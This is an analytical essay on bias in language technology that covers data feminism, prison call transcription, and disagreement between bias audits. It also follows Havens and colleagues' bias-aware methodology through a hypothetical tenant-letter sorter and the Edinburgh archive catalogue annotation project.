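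Markl also draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, whose "matrix of domination" is the overall organisation of a society in which different oppressions arise, combine and persist. Because they combine, a Black woman's situation isn't simply a Black man's plus a white woman's. Collins distinguishes four domains of power, each of which would send a researcher to different evidence:

- The structural domain consists of laws and institutions. Housing law determines which repairs a landlord must make.
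- The disciplinary domain is where officials apply and enforce rules. The researcher would compare the association's written policy with how staff treat particular tenants.
- The hegemonic domain consists of ideas that make the arrangement seem natural, such as the belief that a reasonable person writes in standard English.
- The interpersonal domain is everyday life. It includes the tenant who apologises for writing again about a health hazard.

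Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism* (2020) turns ideas of this kind into seven principles for working with data. Markl converts them into questions about speech and language datasets. For the letter sorter, they might work like this:

| Principle | What a researcher would look for |
|---|---|
| Examine power | Who ordered and owns the sorter, who gains from it, and whose letters are missing |
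| Challenge power | Whether to refuse the project, or to collect figures that the office doesn't keep, such as unrepaired mould |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | What tenants know from living with damp and waiting for replies |
| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Whether "urgent" and "routine" leave room for damage that builds up over months |
| Embrace pluralism | Whether tenants helped to write the guideline, and where they disagreed |
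| Consider context | Why the association kept letters but no transcripts of phone calls |
| Make labor visible | Who labelled the 2,000 letters, with what training, time and pay |

Most of these lead to facts that somebody could look up or ask about, but "Challenge power" commits the researcher to act. A person could accept everything the researcher found about the sorter and still think the association should use it.

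### More accurate transcripts of prisoners' calls

Some American prisons use speech recognition to monitor prisoners' phone calls. Commercial speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American English. Someone concerned with bias could try to fix this by recording more of these speakers, but Markl argues that more accurate recognition may make it easier for the authorities to harm prisoners and their communities.

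Markl's source was a 2021 Thomson Reuters Foundation investigation into Verus, a LEO Technologies system that transcribes calls and searches them for keywords. According to The Star's *‘Scary and chilling’* (2021), a reprint of the investigation, the sheriff of Suffolk County, New York, called Verus a key tool against gangs and violent crime, but the county jail scanned up to 600,000 minutes of calls a month, on a much wider range of subjects. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that many prison phone companies had made AI monitoring a default part of their service. In May 2026, LEO Technologies announced a five-year, $106 million contract with the Federal Bureau of Prisons, according to Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026). The company now also sells a product that identifies speakers by voice, "even when they don't want to be identified",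 according to its product page, which The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* quoted.

LEO Technologies has defended Verus as a "non-biased, objective tool" because it analyses only the transcribed words and not the caller's identity. This is a weak defence if the software transcribes some dialects less accurately than others, since the errors will be in the words it analyses. If the company equalised the error rates, its claim to be unbiased would become more plausible, but prisoners would still have no way to refuse monitoring except by not phoning their families. They may also pay for the monitoring, as Prison Phone Justice reported that an October 2025 decision by the Federal Communications Commission lets phone companies pass the cost on to prisoners and detainees.

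The case is hard because bad transcripts don't protect prisoners either. A misheard phrase can bring an innocent call to an investigator's attention. Better speech recognition should reduce these mistakes, but it also lets officials reliably search more conversations. Whether prisoners end up better or worse off depends on how officials use the transcripts, which Markl does not measure.

People who think the monitoring is justified should want equal error rates. Opponents of the monitoring have a reason to withhold the recordings, but the same recordings could improve dictation software for people who find typing difficult. Contributors often can't choose between these uses. For example, Mozilla releases the recordings in its Common Voice speech collection under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose.

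### Harms that somebody had to measure

Common Voice is also a case where counting errors revealed more than examining power would have. Mozilla set it up to collect diverse voices. Volunteers agree to publish their recordings, other volunteers check them, and Mozilla asks the checkers to allow for different accents. Markl asked who was harmed in compiling the English collection and found it unclear that anyone was.

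Yet Martin and Tang had found in 2020 that DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser trained on an earlier version of the collection, performed worse for speakers of African American English. Markl writes that this "could not have been anticipated from the documentation". Even in the later release that Markl examined, 51% of the recordings had no accent label. Someone who knew the history of race in America might well have suspected a problem, but finding out how large the gap is, or whether the next version has closed it, requires running the recogniser on recordings and counting its mistakes.

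Measuring a bias can also correct a reasonable guess about its cause. Bhandari describes a study in which Rao and co-authors had language models score interview transcripts from Indian and British job seekers. Swapping in names that signalled caste or religion did not by itself change the scores. Indian candidates still got lower scores because of how they spoke, so hiding their names would not have removed the bias.

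Even the direction of a bias can be surprising. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) made language models choose between equally qualified job candidates, and the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. A researcher who expected the models to reproduce existing class inequality would have predicted the opposite. The result may not carry over to real hiring, where candidates are rarely equally qualified and a model may not have to choose.

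### How far measurement goes, and whether "power" explains anything

Defenders of bias measurement say that others can repeat a test, use it to compare systems and act on the result. Buyers already ask which model scores best, but comparison is the weakest part of this defence. Guey and colleagues ran ten bias tests on ten models. Eight tests detected gender bias but disagreed on which models had more of it. Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings) was 0.07, while randomly shuffled rankings averaged 0.12. With so few models, the study could have missed weak agreement. Adding six weaker models made several of the tests more internally consistent but did not increase agreement between tests. This suggests that the tests measure different things under one name, as Blodgett and colleagues had complained.

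Measuring bias can lead to action, as an example from Delobelle and colleagues shows. In 2014, Amazon began developing a résumé-ranking tool that ranked women below men. Once the company knew this, it edited the program, then stopped using it for ranking and kept a reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. But Amazon did not tell the public at the time, so applicants could not withdraw and regulators could not step in. The measurement was useful mainly to the people who already controlled the tool, which we notice only if we ask who had power.

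Critics can fairly object that some of this writing uses "power" too vaguely to explain much, since the word covers a manager's authority, men's position in society and Amazon's size. The objection applied equally to "bias" in the 146 papers, and the remedy for both words is to make specific claims. For example, the claim that the repairs manager alone set the guideline, and that tenants could not change it, can be checked against the minutes.

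A more serious objection is that research on power assumes what it should prove. Markl writes that language technologies will reproduce oppression unless designers explicitly build them to benefit marginalised communities. Markl uses two speech collections to illustrate this claim, not to prove it. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) calls attempts to reform algorithms "largely unsuccessful" and criticises them for ignoring the surrounding power structures. But the reforms may have failed because few people tried them. Ghosh and Wilson found that only 10.6% of the papers they read included recommendations for putting the results into practice.

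One reply from researchers who study power is that bias tests contain assumptions too. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues discuss a test in which a model fills in the blank in "People who came from ___ are pirates" and counts as biased if it favours some countries over others, such as Somalia over Austria. Austria has no coast, so whoever wrote the test had to decide that a good model should ignore geography.

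The other reply is that a study can assume that power matters and still discover facts that the assumption doesn't guarantee. Markl found no clear victim in the making of Common Voice. Markl also found that the US Department of Defense paid for Switchboard, an older collection of phone conversations, and that most speakers in the part Markl examined were students at American universities.

This reply works only if the researcher says in advance what would count against the claim. Suppose the association lets tenants rewrite the guideline, staff relabel the letters, and the letters about mould still end up at the bottom of the pile. The manager's control of the guideline would then be a poor explanation for their position, and the firm should check whether its scanner can read the handwriting.

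## The bias-aware methodology, step by step

Blodgett and colleagues told NLP researchers to engage with the people their systems affect, but left open how to find those people and how to work with them. Havens and colleagues wrote their "bias-aware methodology" to fill that gap. Havens (2021) recalls in *Reflections on my first PhD Publication* that there was plenty of evidence that researchers should work with stakeholders and with other disciplines, but hardly any guidance on how. The methodology is meant for any NLP project, whether the team makes a dataset, develops an algorithm or adapts an existing one.

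It has two aims. One is reproducibility. Researchers normally call a study reproducible if someone can rerun it and get the same numbers, but Havens and colleagues also want a record of the time, place and people behind the numbers, so that anyone repeating the study can look for a similar setting. The other aim is to bring more perspectives into NLP. If every team states whose perspectives it considered, later teams can see which settings nobody has studied.

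Havens and colleagues define biased language as language that creates or reinforces inequitable power relations by restricting some people's identity or favouring other people's. A letter that calls the family upstairs "animals" probably qualifies, and so would the tag "abusive" on a letter from a tenant who was only blunt. But the definition can't cover a phone call that nobody transcribed, because the dataset contains no words from it. The researchers deal with such absences separately, by asking whom the research leaves out.

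The procedure consists of three activities: examining power relations, explaining the bias of focus, and applying NLP methods. Havens and colleagues recommend doing them in parallel because each informs the others. For example, if a developer processing the scans finds that the software can't read handwriting, they have also found a group of tenants whom the project excludes.

### Examining power relations

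The researcher starts by listing the stakeholders, meaning everyone who produces, manages, uses or is represented in the data. Havens and colleagues name five groups:

- the researchers themselves
- the people who produced the data
- the institutions that provide access to it
- the people whom the data represent
- the people who use the data

For each group, the researcher records whether it is dominant or minoritized (treated as lesser or left out) in the setting under study, and notes any limits on what they could find out. The same person can be dominant in one setting and minoritized in another.

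The researcher then does participatory action research, which means studying the situation jointly with representatives of all five groups in order to improve it. Havens and colleagues don't want researchers to turn up as experts with a system to deliver. What the researchers learn from this work should help them answer four "power relations questions", adapted from Niamh Moore's writing on feminist community archives:

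1. Who or what does the research include?
2. Who or what does it exclude?
3. How will the research define knowledge?
4. Who has agency, and who can be empowered?

Havens and colleagues mostly answer the question about knowledge in advance, by telling researchers to treat knowledge as situated. In their own sample answers, they promise to publish their labels as one interpretation among others and to have a person check whatever their program flags. They also say that researchers using stakeholders' input should begin from the perspective of minoritized people and weigh insights from the different groups equally.

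When stakeholders are dead, anonymous or unwilling to talk, the researcher writes a data biography, an account of who collected and owns a dataset, and where, when, why and how they collected it. Havens later added advice for two common problems. A team with a huge number of stakeholders should gather as diverse a group as it can and base its decisions on the people at the margins. A team with too little time for collaboration should describe its setting, and the power relations in it, in detail.

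### Explaining the bias of focus

Few projects could study every bias at once, so the researcher chooses one, defines it, and explains how it relates to others. Havens and colleagues recommend writing the definition with experts in the subject, such as critical race theorists for a project on racial bias. For gender, they point to a taxonomy by Yasmeen Hitti and co-authors that separates structural bias, as in "A lawyer must always carry his phone", from contextual bias, as in "All girls are sensitive". The choice affects the technical work because a program could find many cases of structural bias by looking for pronouns, but identifying contextual bias depends on what a sentence implies.

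Because different forms of oppression combine, Havens and colleagues want each project to be a case study of particular people in a particular time and place. The researcher states a problem and some first hypotheses, gathers information through interviews and observation, revises the hypotheses and writes up the story. The write-up should also discuss the good or harm that using the work elsewhere could do.

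If the likely harms outweigh the benefits, it may be best not to build the system. Blodgett and colleagues had also wanted researchers to consider this option.

### Applying NLP methods

Havens and colleagues let researchers choose their own techniques, but ask them to write a data statement, a structured description of the dataset, that reports the known biases of the tools they use. The paper lists studies to start from, including work on gender, racial and age bias in word embeddings and on gender bias in part-of-speech tagging and machine translation. Havens and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their instructions to annotators, describe how they trained any model, and involve subject experts and minoritized stakeholders in deciding how to test the result for bias.

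The paper recommends that people who work on algorithms make bias visible as well as try to reduce it. For example, a firm could publish the kinds of letter its sorter tends to underrate instead of announcing that it has "debiased" the sorter.

Reporting a tool's known biases covers only those that somebody has looked for, which is a bigger problem with large pre-trained models than it was with the tools of 2020. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, Havens, Bach and colleagues (2025) avoided such models because they wanted to find biases in one collection of text and could not have separated them from biases the model had learned in its earlier training. Their simpler classifiers scored lower than state-of-the-art models typically do. That trade-off was sensible in a study of bias, but few companies would make it.

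### The procedure applied to the tenants' letters

Suppose the software firm follows the procedure from the beginning, before anyone has labelled a letter. The developers might fill in the stakeholder groups like this:

| Group | At the housing association | Dominant or minoritized |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The firm's developers | Dominant over tenants, but dependent on the managers for the contract |
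| Producers | Tenants who wrote letters, and office workers whose reply dates and labels become data | Tenants are minoritized. Office workers are dominant over tenants but not over managers |
| Institution providing access | The association and its managers | Dominant |
| People represented | Tenants, their households, and neighbours they complain about | Minoritized, especially neighbours, who never see the letters |
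| Users | Office workers, and later other landlords | Dominant over tenants |

Havens and colleagues define stakeholders by their relation to the data, so the table can miss people whom the system affects but the data omit. For example, a tenant who always phones has produced no letters, may appear in none, and doesn't use the sorter. But this tenant will wait longer if the association sends repair crews to urgent letter-writers first. Developers can add such people when they answer the question about exclusion, but only if they look beyond the five groups.

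The developers interview the three office workers and the repairs manager. They also meet eight tenants who write letters, and ask the front desk to introduce them to three who never write. They then answer the four questions.

**Who or what does the research include?** It includes eight years of legible letters in English with the dates of the replies, as well as the views of the staff and the eleven tenants.

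**Who or what does it exclude?** It leaves out phone calls, visits, letters in other languages and much of the handwriting. It also leaves out tenants who have moved away or given up complaining. The developers can't reach most former tenants, so they write a data biography and learn that for the first five years, staff scanned only the letters they couldn't deal with the same day, so many of the emergencies they handled fastest are missing.

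**How will the research define knowledge?** A reply time measures how quickly the office replied, which may have little to do with how dangerous the problem was. The project needs tenants' knowledge of living with mould, a surveyor's knowledge of its causes, and the office workers' knowledge of which repairs need a specialist. The developers decide to treat each label as somebody's judgment and to record who made it.

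**Who has agency, and who can be empowered?** The manager can rewrite the guideline, the developers can move the threshold for "urgent", and the office workers can read further down the pile, but tenants can only complain. The manager agrees to let two tenants help draft the guideline and to let any tenant ask for a person to reread a letter.

The developers choose delay caused by writing style as their bias of focus. With help from a housing lawyer and a linguist, they define it as ranking a letter lower because of how the tenant writes, when the reported danger is the same. This bias overlaps with others related to class, first language and disability. For example, a dyslexic tenant who writes by hand may face both this bias and the scanner's errors.

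Several technical decisions now change:

| Decision | Original plan | New plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the remaining letters | Infer urgency from reply times | Label more letters by hand | The data biography shows that many fast replies are missing |
| Meaning of "urgent" | Danger within two days | Also damage to health that builds up over months | Tenants describe living with mould |
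| Unreadable and non-English letters | Drop them | Send them straight to a person | The developers list who is excluded |
| Disagreement between annotators | Majority vote | Keep every label, and have a person check the letter | The developers treat labels as judgments |
| Testing | Overall accuracy | Also compare pairs of letters that report one danger in two styles | The bias of focus requires it |
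| Sale to other landlords | No conditions | A data statement warns against use on text messages | The developers consider harms in other settings |

A careful engineer might have made some of these changes without considering power. Anyone who saw how many scans were unreadable could have sent them to a person. Ordinary testing is less likely to have led to the guideline change, because the test labels would have followed the same two-day rule.

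The developers still have to ask whether to build the sorter at all. The office receives about 40 letters each working day. At two minutes a letter, three people could read them all in under half an hour each morning, and someone would see the letter about mould on the day it arrived. This looks like a good reason not to build the sorter, at least for this landlord. But the firm would lose a contract by saying so, and Havens and colleagues don't suggest that anyone other than the researcher should make the decision.

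### Where the instructions conflict

The two rules for handling stakeholders' views, to begin from minoritized people and to weigh all groups equally, seem to contradict each other. On the most charitable reading, they apply at different stages. Researchers look to minoritized people's lives to decide which questions come first, then give evidence the same weight whoever provides it. This is close to Harding's view. The developers would start from the tenant's question about why mould has to wait, and when answering it they would take the manager's records of available crews as seriously as the tenants' accounts.

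That reading fits the 2020 paper better than it fits Havens's 2021 advice that teams with many stakeholders should base their decisions, as well as their questions, on the people at the margins. Equal weight also can't mean one vote for each group, because at the housing association the developers, the managers and the sorter's users would then outvote the tenants by three groups to two.

The paper also contains a plainer contradiction. Havens and colleagues call eliminating bias impossible when discussing methods, but in the conclusion they advise researchers "to put eliminating bias at the center of their research". People can reasonably work towards a goal they will never fully achieve, as road safety campaigners do when they aim for no deaths. The two statements are also easier to reconcile if "bias" means perspective in the first and harm in the second. Havens came close to this distinction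 in 2021, writing that everyone has a perspective, that this isn't necessarily bad, and that problems arise when someone presents one perspective as universal or neutral.

Havens has since moved away from eliminating bias as a general goal. The doctoral thesis *Recalibrating machine learning for social biases* (Havens, 2024) argues for acknowledging social biases instead of removing them. In 2025, Havens and colleagues accepted that removal suits some uses, but said that removing bias from an archive does harm because it erases evidence of past injustice.

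This later position makes sense for an archive, whose readers can take a warning into account, but it works less well for the letter sorter. If the firm tells the office that the program ranks apologetic letters too low, and the staff keep following the ranking, the tenant with the mould waits just as long. Nobody needs to preserve the pattern in the program as historical evidence, since the letters will still exist. The firm should remove as much of the pattern as it can and disclose what remains.

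Another problem is that researchers decide who counts as dominant, although they are stakeholders too and often dominant ones. The 2020 paper says in advance that biased systems will harm people outside the most powerful social group. If that were always true, researchers who misjudged who is powerful would also misjudge who needs protection. But it isn't always true, at least in tests, since the language models that Guey and colleagues studied nearly always preferred the working-class candidate.

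In the researchers' defence, they have to start with some list of stakeholders, and the procedure gives others a chance to correct them. Havens and colleagues tell researchers to record the limits of their list. They marked their own list "version 1" and planned to revise it until the project ended, so the first list is best understood as a hypothesis. But the researchers also choose the representatives who are supposed to correct them, which weakens this defence.

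The labels are also crude. The paper sorts people into "dominant" and "minoritized", even though it draws on *Data Feminism*, whose principles include rethinking binaries. The office workers fit neither label, because they have power over tenants but little over managers. Researchers could solve most of this by recording who has power over whom, and in which decision. The paper's remark that one person can be both allows for this.

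The procedure has no rule for settling conflicts, and this gap would trouble a working team most. Suppose the office workers want to keep the "abusive" tag because a tenant once threatened one of them, while tenants want it gone because staff might put off phoning anyone who has it. Both groups have a point, and the developers can document both views, but the program either shows the tag or doesn't. If nobody has agreed on how to decide, the managers will decide because they are paying, using their existing power to settle a dispute that the procedure was meant to open up.

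Havens and colleagues might reply that a universal rule would be the sort of context-free answer they reject, and that they meant the procedure as a starting point for others to adapt. This is fair, but a team can adopt its own rule without claiming that it suits everyone. The association and the tenants could agree at the outset that neither side can impose a label on the other, or that an outside mediator will choose the label. In 2025, Havens and colleagues reported that one community's preferred way of handling bias may harm another, and called for more research on such trade-offs.

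The procedure also has no rule for when to stop. There is always another group to consult and another bias in the tools to look up. The paper advises building the necessary time and money into the project plan, which at least makes the limit explicit. A team could also stop once several interviews in a row have changed none of its technical decisions, provided it has already spoken to the people it found hardest to reach.

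### Luthra and Zijlma's Bias-Aware Framework

Researchers who accept that everything is biased may conclude that they can do nothing useful. Luthra and Zijlma named this "bias paralysis" in *From Bias Paralysis to Bias as a Category of Analysis* (2025) and proposed a "Bias-Aware Framework" to overcome it. They work at the Huygens Institute in Amsterdam and wrote for people in the digital humanities, who study history and culture with computers. They developed the framework using interviews with four projects on colonial and slavery archives.

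The companion paper, *So, Everything Is Biased... Now What?!* by Zijlma and Luthra, gives an example from the wills of the Dutch East India Company. In 2017, the Dutch National Archives put scans of the wills online with a digital copy of a nineteenth-century index. The index lists about 10,000 European men who made wills. It omits women who made wills jointly with them, and enslaved people who appear in the wills as beneficiaries, property or witnesses. One will mentions "Free Christian woman Magdalena van Boegis", but nobody could find her by searching the index. Luthra and other researchers later used NLP to find such people in transcripts of the wills. Standard software categories for names were too simple, so the team designed its own, which also recorded roles, gender and legal status.

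The framework has three components. A thesaurus, which the project later called a vocabulary, breaks "bias" into more specific problems, such as harmful language and gaps in the records. A model of a dataset's life divides it into five stages (set up, collect, process, analyse, and preserve and share) and shows where each problem can arise. Guidelines for each stage list questions to ask and actions to take. The same problem can take different forms from stage to stage. During set-up, for instance, representation concerns whose scholarship informs the project. During collection it concerns whose perspectives the data capture, and during processing, how well the categories fit people's lives.

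The most useful difference from the 2020 procedure is that teams can scale their effort to their resources. Combatting Bias, the project behind the framework, sorts its recommendations into "good", "better" and "best", a format borrowed from the archivist Alicia Chilcott. For gaps in an archive, the recommendations run from basic documentation up to working with communities. Havens and colleagues instead treat joint research as the normal method and documentation as the fallback. A small team will probably find the Dutch version less discouraging, but it also makes it easier for a well-funded team to do the minimum and describe that as "good". At the housing association, for example, the firm could record which letters it dropped and never speak to a tenant.

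Luthra and Zijlma face less of a contradiction over eliminating bias because they reject that goal outright. Historians need the original biases of their sources as evidence and only want to stop computers from amplifying them. The Combatting Bias project reached this position gradually. According to its *Project Methodology*, partners asked at the first meeting what it meant to "combat" bias, and the team came to avoid phrases such as "mitigating bias" and spoke of reducing harm instead. In its guidelines, however, the project still tells researchers to document their "bias mitigation strategies". The team also gave up on defining standards, which it thought too rigid for ethics.

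The framework is no better tested than the 2020 procedure. In 2025, Luthra and Zijlma wrote that they were still validating it through workshops and expert consultations. They also report that they reviewed the literature systematically, but Combatting Bias' *Resource List* (2024) says that the team chose its entries without a systematic method and that the list reflects the team's own interests and networks. The team drew on this list for the framework's vocabulary, so the vocabulary may omit some kinds of bias. The guidelines acknowledge this and give cognitive biases as an example.

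### Who has used the 2020 procedure

Luthra and Zijlma seem to have developed the Dutch framework independently of the earlier methodology, despite the similar names. They don't include the 2020 paper in their references.

The clearest uses of the 2020 procedure involve Havens, who presented it as the first contribution of the 2024 thesis and applied it to the catalogue of a university archive in Edinburgh. According to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Finding her name in the archive*, Newcastle's Special Collections will use Havens's models to check their own catalogues for gender bias, with Havens on the team. This is a good sign for the models, but people can use them without listing stakeholders or answering the four questions. Other researchers have cited the 2020 paper for its claim that data are situated, which they can also do without following the procedure.

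As a result, it is hard to know how much the procedure depends on the person using it. Two teams could work through the same tenants' letters, choose different representatives and reach opposite conclusions about the "abusive" tag. They would at least have recorded whom they asked, which was part of the first aim. To find out whether their sorters would treat tenants any better than one built in the usual way, someone would have to build both kinds and compare them.

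## The methodology applied to a university archive's catalogue

Havens and colleagues tried their procedure on the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue. The work ran from 2020 to 2025 and became Havens's doctoral thesis. An archive keeps letters, lecture notes, photographs and other records, and its staff write a description of each collection or item so that people can find it. A staff member told the team that students and the public treat the catalogue as an unbiased source of facts. If a description mentions a woman only as somebody's wife, these readers may never learn what else she did.

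### Why an archive, and what the team took from it

Havens and colleagues had practical reasons for choosing catalogue descriptions. The text and the standards that cataloguers follow are both public, which helps researchers trace how the language changed. Few people had used NLP on such text at a large scale. The archive had also accepted responsibility, in its policy, for biased language in older entries. In the University of Edinburgh's *Introducing the University Archives*, an interviewee recalls that when staff gave Havens all their catalogue data, they were already asking whether their descriptions represented people accurately.

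The people who controlled the data wanted someone to look for bias in it, which is unusual. The case therefore can't show how the procedure would work at a company that didn't want to know about bias in its data.

Havens downloaded the descriptions in 2020 and removed duplicate sentences, which left 966,763 words from 1,231 collections. The smallest collection contributed 7 words and the largest 156,747, about a sixth of the total. *Archival Metadata Descriptions from the University of Edinburgh Centre for Research Collections* (Havens, Alex and colleagues, 2020), the published record of the data, credits the archive and its staff as co-creators.

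The team had planned to look only for stereotypes. But in group interviews, the archivists said they had noticed gender bias in how little the catalogue recorded about women compared with men. The team therefore added a label for omissions, which the annotators used more than any other label that depends on social context. This is the project's clearest example of stakeholder consultation changing a technical decision.

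### Eleven labels for gendered and biased language

*Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset and defines eleven labels, four of which classify people's names.

| Label | What annotators marked | Example from the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine, Masculine, Non-binary or Unknown | A person's name, classified by the gendered words in the same description | "Niecks", a candidate for the chair of music in 1891 (Unknown) |
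| Gendered Pronoun | Words such as "he" and "her" | "He obtained surgical qualifications" |
| Gendered Role | Words such as "wife" and "Lady" | A 1797 map "for Ladies Needlework" |
| Generalization | A gendered term for a group that may include other people | A class on "Diseases of Women" |
| Occupation | A paid job title | "surgeon with the Indian Medical Service" |
| Omission | Leaving out someone's presence or contribution, or defining them by their relation to someone else | A portrait that includes "Picasso and his mistress" |
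| Stereotype | Reducing a person to an expected role or a single aspect | Jewel "took an active interest in her husband's work" |
| Empowering | Reclaiming a derogatory word | None found |

Of these labels, only Generalization, Omission and Stereotype mark language that the team considered biased in itself. The word "he", for example, isn't biased, but if it far outnumbers "she" across the catalogue, men probably take up more of the archive.

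Readers can disagree about even the team's chosen examples. The description of Jewel also records that she wrote a preface to one of her husband's books and a foreword to another. Some readers will still think it reduces her to a helper, while others will think it accurately describes how she spent her time.

Five women annotated the text. Havens was the lead annotator and hired four other doctoral students with experience in gender studies or archives. The hired annotators each worked 72 hours at £18.52 an hour, almost twice the minimum wage. Two of them labelled names and gendered words, the other two labelled occupations, omissions and stereotypes, and Havens used all the labels. The annotators had instructions to read the descriptions from a present-day perspective, even though some were more than a century old.

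The finished dataset has 11,888 descriptions and 55,260 labels. Nine labels remain, because nobody used Non-binary and Empowering is not in the final data. The paper reports 399,957 words of text and describes them as the first 20% of the catalogue data, but this is about 41% of the words that the team reported extracting in 2020. The data statement in the same paper gives a total of 255,943 words. The method aims at reproducibility, but anyone repeating the study would have to find out which text the annotators read.

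### Why agreement was low

The team measured inter-annotator agreement with F1, a score that combines two proportions. For example, Havens and one hired annotator both looked for omissions in the same files. Havens marked 4,635 passages, the hired annotator marked 2,290, and 1,376 of them matched or overlapped. Precision is the share of the hired annotator's passages that Havens had also marked, which is 1,376 / 2,290 ≈ 0.60. Recall is the share of Havens's passages that the hired annotator had also marked, which is 1,376 / 4,635 ≈ 0.30. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number:

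2 × 0.60 × 0.30 / (0.60 + 0.30) ≈ 0.40

An F1 of 1 means perfect agreement. Averaged across all pairs of annotators, F1 was about 0.43 for both Omission and Stereotype, and 0.96 for gendered pronouns. For Stereotype, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the pair.

Havens and colleagues say the scores reflect the subjectivity of gender bias. That is surely part of the explanation, but some of the disagreement came from an unclear rule. Havens and one hired annotator marked an incomplete name as an omission unless the full name appeared in the same description. The annotator in the example above didn't mark it if the full name appeared anywhere in the collection. Two people who agreed completely about gender bias could therefore differ on hundreds of names. The rule also means that a count of omissions partly measures how often cataloguers shortened names, including men's.

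The same annotator also used two other labels in an unusual way. She marked women's honours and achievements as Empowering and men's as Stereotype, because the catalogue consistently focused on achievements in areas of life that men had dominated. This is a thoughtful reading of the catalogue as a whole, but few people would expect a mention of a man's medal to be labelled Stereotype.

### How five sets of labels became one

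To train a classifier, the team merged the annotators' labels. For names and gendered words, the team used majority voting where three people had labelled the same passage differently, and dropped one annotator's name labels because she had made frequent mistakes. For Omission and Stereotype, the team kept every label that wasn't clearly an error, even if only one person had given it. When two people had put the same label on overlapping passages, the team kept the longer one. Merging reduced the 76,543 labels to 55,260. The team also planned to publish each annotator's labels separately, in keeping with perspectivism, which holds that differing labels on subjective tasks can all be valid.

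Keeping every label preserves what only one annotator notices. At the housing association, the letter about mould would be labelled urgent if one of three office workers thought it was. But this rule gives the most influence to whoever marks the most passages. Havens's omission labels have an F1 of 0.91 against the merged dataset, while those of the hired annotator in the example have an F1 of 0.57.

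The rule also preserves unusual definitions. One annotator marked men's honours as stereotypes, and all but nine of that annotator's 1,098 stereotype labels match labels in the merged dataset. A program trained on this dataset may therefore have learned to treat some honours as stereotypes.

### The classifiers

The team then trained the classifiers that they describe in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025). They avoided pretrained models, which could have brought in biases from other text, and built three simpler kinds of classifier:

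- One looks at single words and marks pronouns, gendered roles and generalizations.
- Another marks people's names and occupations.
- The last takes a whole description and decides whether it contains an omission, a stereotype, both or neither. It relies on the words in the description, giving more weight to those that are rare in the rest of the catalogue.

The team split the descriptions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. They also connected the classifiers in "cascades", in which the labels predicted by one classifier become clues for the next. A word such as "Mrs." might help a program to recognise a stereotype, for example. These are the combined scores for Omission and Stereotype:

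| Version | Extra clues | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0.899 | 0.643 | 0.747 |
| Cascade 1 | Gendered words, names and occupations | 0.896 | 0.644 | 0.747 |
| Cascade 2 | Gendered words | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.760 |
| Cascade 3 | Names and occupations | 0.888 | 0.669 | 0.761 |

Havens and colleagues conclude that clues about gendered language improve the detection of bias. The evidence is weak, because the largest gain is 0.014 and using all the clues together produced no gain. Havens, Hosker and colleagues (2023) reported in *Collaboration Across the Archival and Computational Sciences* that gendered words helped most with detecting omissions, and names and occupations with detecting stereotypes. The 2025 scores show the reverse, but by margins of less than 0.01, which are probably too small to be worth interpreting.

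For an archive, precision and recall matter more than the differences between cascades. When the classifiers flagged an omission, an annotator had usually marked one too, but even the best version missed 43% of the omissions in the merged data. An archivist could use the flags to decide which descriptions to review first, but couldn't assume that an unflagged description had no omissions.

### Why the models don't judge better than people

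The best classifier's F1 of 0.76 cannot be compared directly with the 0.43 that the annotators reached with one another. The 0.43 measures how well one annotator's labels match another's, whereas the 0.76 measures how well the classifier's labels match the merged dataset. The annotators averaged 0.79 against the merged dataset, slightly higher than the best classifier, so the scores do not show that the classifier recognises gender bias better than people do.

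That comparison is also slightly unfair. The annotators' labels went into the merged dataset, so nearly everything they marked counts as correct, and their precision is 0.996. The program benefited from training on merged labels from the rest of the catalogue, which let it learn the group's combined habits. Its task was also easier, because it only had to label the right description, while two annotators had to mark overlapping words to count as agreeing.

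A program could score a perfect 1 and still have poor judgment, because programs lose marks for finding any kind of omission that all five annotators overlooked.

In the thesis, Havens concluded that programs can do this kind of annotation, but that the subjectivity of bias makes it hard to generalise from any one approach. The claim that programs can do it holds if "annotation" means reproducing these five people's combined labels.

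### What the archive's staff made of it

The team then held a two-hour workshop to ask whether the models would be useful. They invited 14 people from the university's Heritage Collections, and 10 came, mostly archivists. In the first hour, participants discussed three labelled descriptions from the training data. They then looked at charts and tables of the models' results across the catalogue. The researchers sent participants the transcript and later the findings so that they could correct mistakes.

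Participants liked the idea of a program that picks out descriptions for an archivist to review. They thought it could also help them write guidelines for volunteers, notice their own habits and argue for more staff. Nobody suggested letting the program rewrite anything or asked about the chart of its accuracy. They also called the exercise "intimidating" and "self-revealing", so some may have kept doubts to themselves.

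Participants first worried that the labels marked words for deletion. In many old records, a title and surname such as "Mrs. MacDonald" are all that survives of a woman's identity, and deleting "Mrs." would remove even that. One participant had identified a woman in a painting through the better records of her husband, and found that her money had helped pay for the couple's art collection. The researchers explained that they didn't intend the labels to mark words for deletion, but a program that simply flagged gendered words could easily lead a less careful archive to delete useful evidence.

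Another participant asked why "housekeeping" had no Occupation label. The definition covered only paid job titles, so it left out much of the work women had done and repeated the bias the project was trying to expose. Including unpaid work would be an easy fix, but it would make the labels harder to compare with historical employment statistics, as the team had wanted to do. A separate label for unpaid work might serve both purposes.

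The same participant objected that the annotators had classified the name "Elizabeth II" as Unknown. The team had annotators rely on gendered words in the same description so that they wouldn't guess anyone's gender. This rule makes sense for an obscure person whom nobody can ask, but here it hid one of the few women in the catalogue who held power.

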